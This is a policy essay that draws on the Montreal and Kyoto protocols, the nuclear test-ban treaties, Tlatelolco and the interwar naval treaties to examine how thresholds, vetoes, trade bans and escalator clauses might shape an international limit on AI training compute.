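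Half the groups played a version in which all six contributions were valuable. They set the threshold at six in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six players joined in 82 of those 86. In the other half, only the first three contributions were valuable, so the best agreement had three members while the other three players free rode. These groups set the threshold at three in 59 rounds, but the agreement formed in only 28 of them.

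Most of the failures were deliberate. In 18 of the 31 failed rounds, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three. With equal returns, a member of a three-player agreement would have earned 13.5 points and a free rider 23.5, compared with 10 for everyone if it failed. The blockers therefore gave up 3.5 points each, which McEvoy and colleagues explain by a dislike of inequality. In 22 other rounds all six players joined, even though three of their contributions were wasted.

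If governments behave at all like this, a threat to walk away from an incomplete agreement is more believable than the ten-state model implies. The same resentment could also prevent a smaller but worthwhile agreement. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a review of such experiments, reports that many players fail to adopt institutions that would help them, and lists a lack of opportunities to learn among the main barriers. Kosfeld's players had twenty attempts, and in the first few rounds only one or two of the eleven groups in each version formed a full organisation. Governments may get only one or two attempts at a compute limit. They also differ in size far more than the players did, and no player could gain a permanent lead over the others during negotiations.

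### Montreal: a start in step

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Under *Article 16* (UNEP), it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after states met both conditions. Enough states ratified in time for the January 1989 start.

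Eleven small countries could have satisfied the first test without affecting the ozone layer. The consumption test made sure that most of the large users would start together, and a single country could block the treaty only if it consumed more than a third of the world total. Drafters chose a past year as the base so that no country could gain influence by consuming more during the negotiations.

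After that, each stage began on a fixed date. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each member's consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. The limit was to fall to 80% of that level in July 1993 and to 50% in July 1998. The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, together representing two-thirds of members' consumption, agreed to cancel it.

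An AI agreement could borrow this default. In the MIRI draft, the state that wants a lower ceiling has to win the other's consent. If scheduled reductions took effect unless members voted to cancel them, the state that wants more capable models would have to win the vote.

A developing country could delay each step by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person and stayed below that level. This made joining easier for states that had contributed little to the problem, but the allowance was large. A country of a billion people could have used 300,000 tonnes a year. That is nearly a quarter of the 1.3 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances that the world consumed in 1986, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Members also promised to help with substitutes and finance. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990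 to set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs.

A similar delay in a compute limit would be riskier. CFC consumption grows with the number of refrigerators, whereas a country could import enough chips for a frontier training run within a year or two. A safer version, modeled on the limit of 0.3 kg per person, would let newcomers build up computing capacity for ordinary uses but hold them to the same ceiling on any single training run.

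### Montreal: trade with outsiders

The protocol also made staying out less attractive. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. They also could not give new subsidies or export credits for equipment that would help a non-member produce the chemicals.

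The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those sales counted against its own allowance. Developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members at all. Members could waive the import bans for a non-member that met the same limits and reported its data, so a government could keep its trade without signing.

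The ten-state model shows why a trade ban and a threshold work well together. Suppose each member's trade is worth 1 point to an outsider, and members stop trading with outsiders. An outsider facing k members now gets 4k − k = 3k. If it joins, it gets 4(k + 1) − 10, or 4k − 6. Joining is better once there are more than six members. With seven members, the other three want to join, so all ten end up in the treaty. With only five, each member would do better to leave if the treaty continued without it. A threshold of seven would ensure that the ban started with enough members to draw in the rest. This calculation leaves out the members' own lost trade, which would raise the number of members needed.

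Montreal's members later applied this logic in an amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2016) extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced older chemicals and do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The limits needed 20 ratifications and could start in 2019, while the ban on trade with non-members needs 70 and cannot start before 2033. The amendment is a rare working example of a treaty whose later stage, in this case a penalty for outsiders, depends on how many countries have joined.

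### Tightening by majority vote

Soon after governments signed the protocol, scientists became more pessimistic about the ozone layer, and members needed to make cuts deeper than 50%. Article 2 let them do so without a new treaty. They first had to try for consensus. If that failed, two-thirds of the members voting could order deeper cuts, provided they accounted for at least half of members' consumption. Such a decision bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after they received notice.

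In 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They reached consensus both times, but the possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that held out for better terms risked being outvoted and getting none. A government that lost a vote could leave the treaty, but it would then face the trade bans on non-members.

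The power covered only chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add others, members had to pass an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it. Governments had thus agreed in advance to let others decide how fast they cut the listed chemicals, but each could still refuse limits on new ones.

A rule modelled on this one would partly resolve the MIRI draft's deadlock over lowering the ceiling by removing China's veto. Under such a rule, members could lower the ceiling by a two-thirds vote if those in favour held at least half of members' AI compute. Epoch AI estimates the United States' share at 72%, so no reduction could pass without American support, though the United States would still need other members to make up the two-thirds. China, with about 10%, could be outvoted. The limit could then be lowered as algorithms improved, but China would be signing a treaty that its main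 rival could help tighten against its wishes, and that it could not tighten without that rival's consent. It would probably want something in return, such as a requirement that both countries agree to any change in which models the treaty covers.

### Kyoto: how Russia became pivotal

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for industrialised countries, which together had to cut their emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. It would take effect once 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised states with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The number of states was easy to reach because countries without limits counted towards it, but the emissions share was harder.

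UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Kyoto Protocol* (1997) fixed the weights in a table. The United States had 36.1% of the total, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%. At first no single country could stop the treaty from taking effect, because that required refusals from states with more than 45% of the total, and even the United States had less. In March 2001 the United States announced that it would not ratify, and Australia later refused as well.

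| States that refuse | Share held by the others | Who could then block the treaty alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Nobody |
| United States | 63.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Russia, plus Japan and Germany if they had not ratified |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | The treaty cannot start |

After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, it could still enter into force only if further refusals totalled no more than 8.9 percentage points of emissions. Japan's share was 8.5%, so it could not have blocked the treaty alone. Australia's share was 2.1%, and its refusal reduced the margin to 6.8 points. That would have given Japan and Germany a veto too, but both had ratified just days before Australia announced its decision in June 2002, so only Russia had one. Under a weighted threshold, each refusal can therefore give more states a veto, and drafters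 who test their threshold only against the first refusal will miss some of them.

Russia had received good terms before it had this leverage. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, but they had already fallen by about a third as the Soviet economy collapsed. It could meet the target without doing anything and sell its unused allowances to other countries. Eight months after the American withdrawal, negotiators in Marrakesh nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for managing its forests, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year.

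The European Union could also offer Russia support for joining the World Trade Organization. It agreed terms for Russia's entry in May 2004, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified that autumn, and Kyoto took effect on 16 February 2005. The timing strongly suggests that Russia ratified in exchange for the EU's support, though it might have ratified anyway because the treaty required so little of it. The American exit had also reduced the value of Russia's spare allowances by removing the largest likely buyer.

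The forest credits worked against the treaty's purpose by letting Russia count more carbon against the same target. Members of a compute agreement might similarly offer a pivotal state a higher ceiling or a longer exemption to join. This would be worse than offering money or trade benefits, because it would allow more compute to the developer whose restraint they most wanted.

A threshold of 45% would have denied Russia its veto, since the states other than Russia and the United States accounted for 46.5% of emissions. But the treaty could then have started without either of those two, the largest emitters in the table, and its members would have had to limit their emissions while both remained unrestricted. Drafters who lower a threshold to avoid a state's veto have to decide whether they would still want the agreement without that state. In the ten-state model, the answer depends on how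 much harm the outsider does.

Kyoto's weights also left out countries whose share of emissions would soon grow. China had no emission limit and did not count towards the 55%. By 2007 it had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, according to the encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol*. Shares of AI compute can change much faster, so an agreement with a threshold weighted by computing power needs a recent base year and a rule for updating it.

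### Why the two treaties fared differently

World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact. An international assessment in 2018 found that the ozone layer had begun to recover. Global carbon dioxide emissions dipped in 2009, during the financial crisis, but were higher at the end of Kyoto's first commitment period than at the start. In their basic form, ozone depletion and climate change both closely resemble the ten-state model, and Barrett (1999) lists both among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

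The cost of giving up the product explains much of the difference. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could replace them in most uses, so customers could keep their refrigerators and air conditioning. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. In the ten-state model, this is like reducing the cost of restraint from 10 to 3 while the benefit stays at 4. Each state then gains by acting alone, and the treaty only has to stop others from taking over the business.

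Fossil fuels had no such replacement in 1997. They supplied most of the world's energy, and a government that restricted them would raise costs across its economy while most of the benefit went to people elsewhere. Outsiders were also harder to punish, because customs officers can turn away a shipment of CFCs but almost every product takes energy to make. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a successor to Kyoto would have to enforce both participation and compliance, and doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to do this would be credible or legitimate. He recommends breaking the problem into separate but linked agreements.

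Kyoto also had no quick way to tighten its limits. In Doha in 2012, the members adopted an amendment setting targets for 2013 to 2020, which three-quarters of them had to ratify. The amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A compute limit with the same procedure could be years out of date before its first reduction took effect.

An agreement on training compute would share some of Montreal's advantages, because a handful of companies make the chips and members can refuse to sell them. But like Kyoto, it would require members to give up more than Montreal did, because developers and their governments expect large economic and military gains from more capable models. Better substitutes made Montreal easier to keep, since a refrigerator that runs on another chemical does far less damage to the ozone layer. The main substitute for training compute is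 a better algorithm, which would not help in the same way, because a model that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute is just as dangerous and much harder to detect.

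## Waiting for named states: the nuclear test bans

Kyoto's weighted threshold gave Russia an unplanned veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives a veto to each of 44 named states. Nine of them have not ratified it, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. It is the last of three treaties that restricted nuclear testing in steps. The first two left out the tests that governments could not agree how to verify.

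| Treaty | What it bans | What it leaves out | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests | Two months after signature |
| 1974 (United States and Soviet Union only) | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests and "peaceful" explosions | 1990, though both sides promised to observe the limit from 1976 |
| 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Nothing | Not in force |

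### 1963: banning what others can detect

A nuclear explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away. An underground explosion mainly produces seismic waves, which experts in the early 1960s could not always distinguish from those of an earthquake. The United States and Britain therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

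For three years the two sides argued over the number of inspections. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, when the United States had suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviet Union again said it might accept two or three, but neither side moved further. In July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban, which made inspections unnecessary, and the three governments signed a treaty the next month.

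This treaty also required named states to ratify it before it could take effect, but only the three that had negotiated it. All three wanted the treaty, so the condition caused no delay.

The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and then conducted most of the roughly 2,000 tests in history. A compute limit that first covered the training that is easiest to detect, such as runs in very large data centres, could have a similar result. Developers would put more effort into smaller runs, better algorithms and further training of existing models.

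France and China refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980. France, which had been testing underground in Algeria, began atmospheric tests in the Pacific in 1966 and stopped them in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. Both countries developed hydrogen bombs during these years. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes that they later kept to the treaty's limits without joining.

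The members did not resume atmospheric testing when France and China tested. Shortly before the treaty, President Kennedy had promised that the United States would refrain from atmospheric tests only as long as other states did, so a French or Chinese test would have released it from that promise. The treaty contained no such exception, though a member could withdraw with three months' notice. The members had little reason to withdraw, because they were far ahead of both outsiders and could still develop new weapons through underground testing. A compute limit that seriously held back its members would put them under much more pressure if an outsider kept going.

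### 1974: a limit on size

The 1974 treaty resembles a compute limit more closely, because it allowed an activity up to a stated amount. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and to continue negotiating towards an end to all such tests. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the talks took only five weeks, partly because the leaders wanted something to sign at a summit in July.

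The negotiators knew they could not measure the size of a distant explosion precisely, because the strength of the seismic signal also depends on the rock around the explosion. The two governments therefore agreed to exchange data about their test sites and some past explosions. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

The two governments were to start exchanging data only on ratification, which stalled. In 1976 both promised to observe the limit anyway, but for the next fourteen years they lacked the information they needed to check each other. American critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Scientists couldn't settle the matter, because the same measurements could support an estimate above or below the 150-kiloton limit. Experts eventually accepted lower British estimates of the Soviet tests, but Ifft says he still does not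 know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Technicians ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed the cable to work out the explosion's size. The treaty took effect in December 1990, with new verification rules based partly on this method. It had little left to limit, because the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992.

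Explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, had threatened to hold up the 1974 talks. Nobody could find a way to rule out any military benefit from them, so the negotiators moved them to a separate treaty. That treaty counted any explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, with the same limit of 150 kilotons on each explosion. Drafters of a compute limit could similarly apply different rules to different declared data centres. The same chips can train a model or run one, so this may be easier than establishing what a developer intends.

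### 1996: how 44 states got a veto

Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Most diplomats left the conditions for entry into force until the end, expecting them to be easy. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed history of the talks, shows that these conditions were very hard to settle.

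Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that the treaty should not take effect until every state able to conduct a nuclear test had joined. At the time, eight states could do so, namely the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain suggested a formula that covered exactly these eight, but India, China and Israel objected to being singled out.

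The negotiators then looked for a longer list that would include the eight without appearing to target them. Britain suggested the 37 countries that were due to provide certain monitoring stations or laboratories. India withdrew its stations in response. The chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, switched to a list based on nuclear reactors, from which India could not simply withdraw. Annex 2 of the treaty names the 44 states that had taken part in the 1996 conference and had a power or research reactor according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 have ratified it.

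Other delegations had proposed ways to avoid a deadlock. Australia wanted the states that had ratified to meet two years after signature and decide whether to start the treaty without the rest. In June 1996 Ramaker himself suggested a fallback after five years. If 75 states had ratified by then, the treaty would start automatically unless one of them asked for a conference. The conference could then start the treaty by a two-thirds vote. A state that had ratified but disagreed could put off its obligations until the original condition was met.

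France, the United States and most other delegations wanted some flexibility of this kind, so that no listed country could hold up the treaty indefinitely. Russia and Britain rejected Ramaker's plan, and China joined them in opposing any waiver. With time running out, Ramaker gave in.

The final text lets the states that have ratified do no more than hold regular conferences, where they can agree by consensus on ways to encourage the others to ratify. Several delegates dismissed this in advance as a "handwringing conference". The fourteenth conference took place in September 2025. The ratifying states also can't use the treaty's amendment procedure to shorten the list of states that must ratify, because that procedure is available only once the treaty is in force.

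### India's objection

India had wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons by a set date, but they refused. It also saw Article XIV as an attempt to force it to join. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India would not accept any wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide". Ramaker replied that the article placed no legal obligation on a state that stayed out, and that the conferences could not impose UN sanctions.

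This did not satisfy India, which blocked consensus in Geneva in August 1996. Australia and 127 other states took the text to the UN General Assembly instead. The Assembly adopted the treaty in September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

India might have rejected any treaty without a timetable for disarmament, and the Acronym Institute leaves open whether Article XIV was the cause of its opposition or an excuse. But the article made that opposition far more damaging to everyone else, because the treaty could not enter into force until India joined. The other governments adopted it after India had told the conference it would not join. In May 1998 India conducted a series of nuclear tests, and Pakistan followed with its own.

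### The nine missing states

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. The most recent was Tonga, in July. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine Annex 2 states that are still missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
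| Signed and ratified, then revoked ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. When Russia revoked its ratification, it said it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. A full member that wanted to leave would have to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had forced its decision. Russia did not have to do either because the treaty was not in force.

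In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting secret tests and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Both countries deny the accusation. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia would test only if the United States tested first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). At a UN meeting on 31 August 2026, officials were still warning governments not to resume testing.

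### What works without entry into force

The states that signed the treaty began building its monitoring system without waiting for it to take effect. They set up a preparatory organisation in Vienna, now usually called the CTBTO, and gave it a budget and staff in March 1997. The treaty provides for 321 stations that monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, says the network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. But it depends on voluntary support, and The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems now threaten its work.

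Nuclear testing has also nearly stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 tests in the half-century before the treaty and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since. *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) found that no state had conducted a test explosion after signing. Since 2013, only North Korea, which never signed, has openly tested.

The treaty is probably only partly responsible for the decline in testing. The United States and Russia had stopped testing before the talks began. France carried out six final tests in 1995 and 1996, and China kept testing during the negotiations, so both had time to collect the data they wanted. But India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998 even though neither has signed, which suggests that a test is now politically damaging for countries outside the treaty too.

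The on-site inspections disputed in 1963 are still unavailable. The 1996 treaty has detailed rules for them, but these apply only after it enters into force. A team would arrive within six days of a request, and neither the accusing state nor the accused would vote on whether to send it. A state therefore could not veto inspections on its own territory, whereas the MIRI draft would allow this. Until the treaty enters into force, inspectors cannot use these rules to go to Russian or Chinese test sites and investigate Trump's accusations, which may concern explosions too small for distant instruments to identify with confidence.

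The treaty also doesn't yet impose its full ban on anyone. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, but this duty is weaker and more disputed. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, so they do not have even this duty. The older treaties still apply. If the United States and Russia resumed testing, they would still have to test underground and below 150 kilotons. Because each stage was a separate treaty with its own conditions, the failure of the last one did not undo the others. States negotiating a compute limit could protect their early steps in the same way, by putting chip registration or a high ceiling in an agreement that does not depend on later reductions.

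### Tlatelolco: letting each state waive the conditions

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, had even more demanding conditions. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) sets four. Every eligible state in the region had to ratify, and so did every outside state responsible for territory there. All the nuclear powers had to ratify a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against members. Members also had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

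Each state could waive any or all of these conditions for itself, and the treaty then bound that state without waiting for the rest. Mexico did this in September 1967, seven months after the treaty opened for signature. On 25 April 1969 Barbados became the eleventh state to do so, which was enough to set up the treaty's agency. Without the waiver, the treaty would have taken effect at least 33 years later than it did, because Cuba, the last country in the region to ratify, did so only in October 2002.

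The waiver did not bring in Brazil and Argentina, the states that mattered most because they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. Brazil ratified in 1968 but kept the conditions in place, so the treaty did not bind it until it waived them in 1994. Argentina did not ratify until that year. By then civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, and the two had begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites.

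This was acceptable to most members. Mexico had no plans to build a bomb, so it lost little by committing before Brazil did, and it gained a treaty that Brazil could join later. States that worried more about outsiders had a reason to keep the conditions. If a new nuclear power emerged after the treaty took effect throughout the region, a state that had never waived the condition about nuclear powers could ask to suspend its obligations until the newcomer signed the protocol.

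A similar waiver in the 1996 treaty would have let Britain, France and well over a hundred other states bring its inspections into force among themselves. It would not have bound the United States or China, which could have declined the waiver or stayed out of the treaty. The inspections would therefore have mostly covered countries that nobody suspects of testing.

### Which states a compute limit should name

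The argument for naming states is that an agreement may be useless, or harmful to its members, if one particular state stays out. Russia, Britain and China took this view of the test ban, but it turned out to be wrong for most of the 44 named states. When India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, the five recognised nuclear powers did not resume testing. They already had large arsenals of well-tested weapons, so a few tests by other states did not put them at a serious disadvantage.

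Choosing states by their reactors also gave vetoes to countries that had little to do with the problem. Egypt, Iran and North Korea were not among the original eight, yet any of them can now keep the treaty from entering into force even if all eight ratify. A list of only the eight would have missed the danger from North Korea, which later became a nuclear power, but giving it a veto did not stop it from testing.

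The argument is stronger for direct rivals. Russia revoked its ratification because of the United States' position, not Egypt's. Floyd has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, which would reassure each that the others were bound. Even a list of only these three might have led to deadlock, though, because the United States loses little while the treaty waits. It benefits from the other powers' restraint and remains legally free to test. A compute agreement could have the same problem. If its members voluntarily held back while waiting for a holdout, the holdout would already have much of what it wanted and less reason to join.

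The argument for naming states is stronger for a compute limit than it was for the test ban, provided the ceiling is low enough to hold back frontier developers. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and the country that conducts one still needs years to build an arsenal. An outsider could do a large training run without anyone far away detecting it, and might overtake the members within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind. If so, the United States has good reason to insist on China's membership before accepting such a ceiling, and China has at least as much reason to insist on American membership.

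No other state is in that position today. By the same estimate, the next closest developer is a couple of years behind, which would give members time to negotiate or cut off its chip supply. Naming Britain, France and Japan would let three more states block the agreement while adding little protection. The list would have to be open to revision before the agreement took effect, since another country could build up its computing power in the meantime.

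Even the United States and China should wait for each other only if they mainly fear being overtaken, as in the ten-state model, rather than a catastrophe that any developer might cause. Whichever they fear more, early stages that do not hold anyone back, such as registering chips and testing inspection methods, can take effect without requiring any named state to join.

A long wait would also damage a compute limit more than it has damaged the test ban, because better algorithms allow more capable models under the same compute ceiling, while a ban on nuclear explosions means the same today as it did in 1996. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that took effect three years late would permit models that needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when governments signed the agreement. Drafters could reduce this risk by setting the ceiling when the agreement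 takes effect rather than when states sign it. They could also borrow Ramaker's fallback but shorten the deadline from five years to perhaps one, after which the states that had ratified could vote to go ahead.

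## Limits that loosen when a rival stays out: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The full ban on nuclear tests cannot take effect until all 44 required states ratify it. A treaty can also take effect without a rival and give its members a looser limit than they would have accepted if the rival had joined. Britain, France and the United States did this in 1936, in the last of three treaties that limited the main navies between the world wars. One clause limited guns on their new battleships to 14 inches if Japan and Italy accepted the same limit, and to 16 inches if either did not. A second clause let members exceed the treaty's limits once an outsider had done so. Japan refused, and by mid-1938 both clauses had been triggered.

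### Washington: fewer battleships, more cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building new battleships. On 6 February 1922, in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap many of their ships and limit the rest. The treaty (in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) set each power a total tonnage for battleships and another for aircraft carriers. Japan's battleship total was 60% of the American total, and France and Italy were each allowed a third of it. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new battleship for ten years.

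Members also could not build larger warships for outsiders than they could build for themselves, or transfer their own warships to foreign navies. The MIRI draft would place similar limits on outsiders who rent chips in members' data centres. Such rules do little to limit a state that has its own shipyards, as Japan did.

The 1922 treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Each ship had to stay within 10,000 tons and carry guns of no more than 8 inches, but a government could build as many as it could afford. With battleships restricted, navies competed in cruisers and built many of them up to both limits. By 1930 the United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, totaling 150,000 tons, or exactly 10,000 tons each. A ceiling on the compute used in each training run could have the same effect if it leaves the number of runs unlimited.

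### London, 1930: totals for three of the five

The next treaty set total tonnage limits for the types of ship that the Washington treaty had left without them, but these limits bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. The figures below, in tons, come from the Washington treaty's text and from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

| Type of ship (year of limit) | United States | Britain and dominions | Japan | France | Italy |
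|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no total | no total |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no total | no total |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no total | no total |
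| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no total | no total |

The American allowances from 1930 add up to 526,200 tons, slightly more than the country's battleship total. The gap in the Washington Treaty was therefore about as large as the tonnage its best-known limit covered.

Japan's naval leaders disliked the terms. *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State* relays a newspaper report that the chief of the naval staff, Admiral Kanji Kato, had objected to having only 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The final text kept that ratio but staged American construction, so the United States could not complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until the first was finished, the United States would have 150,000 tons, and Japan's 108,400 tons would be 72% of that.

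France and Italy signed the treaty without joining the part that set these totals. They accepted other parts, including limits on the size of submarines and a longer pause in battleship building, with some exemptions for themselves. All five governments were to decide later when the totals would apply between the three powers and the other two. In the meantime, Britain had to limit its destroyers while France could build as many submarines as it liked.

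Article 21 dealt with this danger through an escalator clause. If a member judged that an outsider's new warship construction materially affected its security, it told the other two how much extra tonnage it needed, in which categories and why. It could then build that tonnage without their consent, and they could increase their own tonnage proportionately in the same categories. For example, if French submarines led Britain to add 10% to its destroyers, the United States and Japan could each add 10% to theirs, even if France threatened neither of them.

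Members were using Article 21 rather freely by the end. They could invoke it only in response to new construction by an outsider, but each member judged for itself whether that condition was met. In December 1936, two weeks before the treaty expired, Britain had decided to invoke it to convert four cruisers, and Japan told Washington that it was ready to do the same to keep more submarines than its allowance. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the Japanese message pointed to the British decision and to a suggestion by the American government.

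### Japan leaves

The Washington Treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless one of its five members gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice at the end of December 1934, as *Time* reported that week. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, wrongly puts the Japanese notice at the end of a 24-year period, when it came less than thirteen years after the signing. The London treaty's tonnage limits also expired on 31 December 1936.

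The five powers met in London to negotiate a replacement. Japan wanted the same upper limit for every navy in place of the 5:5:3 ratio, and left in January 1936 when the others would not negotiate on that basis. Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, told senators in his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that equal fleets would have made Japan superior, because the United States and Britain had more to defend. France and Italy also refused to renew the ratios. The remaining governments could give up or agree on a more limited treaty.

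Britain, France and the United States signed the smaller treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships until the end of 1942, but not total tonnage (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Members had to announce each year's building programme, send each other the details of every major warship, and then wait four months before starting work on it. They also agreed to lay down no more heavy cruisers, a type of ship the Washington limits had encouraged, before 1943.

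### Fourteen inches or sixteen

Article 4 of the 1936 treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on battleships and lowered the gun limit from 16 inches to 14. But the gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to agree to the lower figure before the treaty took effect, and no later than 1 April 1937. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain wanted smaller guns largely to save money, while American planners distrusted Japan and insisted on this provision.

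Japan and Italy could thus each veto the lower limit, but neither could stop the treaty from taking effect, because only its signatories had to ratify it.

Britain tried to isolate Japan. According to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, the British ambassador in Tokyo was about to tell Japan that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had all agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan would have to decide whether to be the only power opposed. It refused on 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline, according to the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, in Hansard (1937), the official record of parliamentary debates.

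The limit rose automatically from 14 to 16 inches. Because Britain ratified the treaty only on 29 July (UK Parliament, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1936), it was not yet in force, and the 14-inch limit never bound anyone.

The 14-inch limit still affected what Britain built. Guns and turrets take years to design and make, so the navy had to choose before it knew which limit would apply, and it gave the two battleships of its 1936 programme 14-inch guns. The United States waited longer. In June 1937 it again asked the other Washington powers what they intended, mainly to get an answer from Japan, because President Roosevelt would soon have to choose the guns for new American battleships. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan had decided to refuse again. The Americans then chose 16-inch guns.

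### Acting on rumours

Raising the tonnage limit was harder because the treaty set no higher limit that would take effect automatically. Members had to use the main escalator clause, Article 25, which applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits. A member that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly how far it meant to depart from the limits and why. The members would then consult and try to keep the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, every member could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

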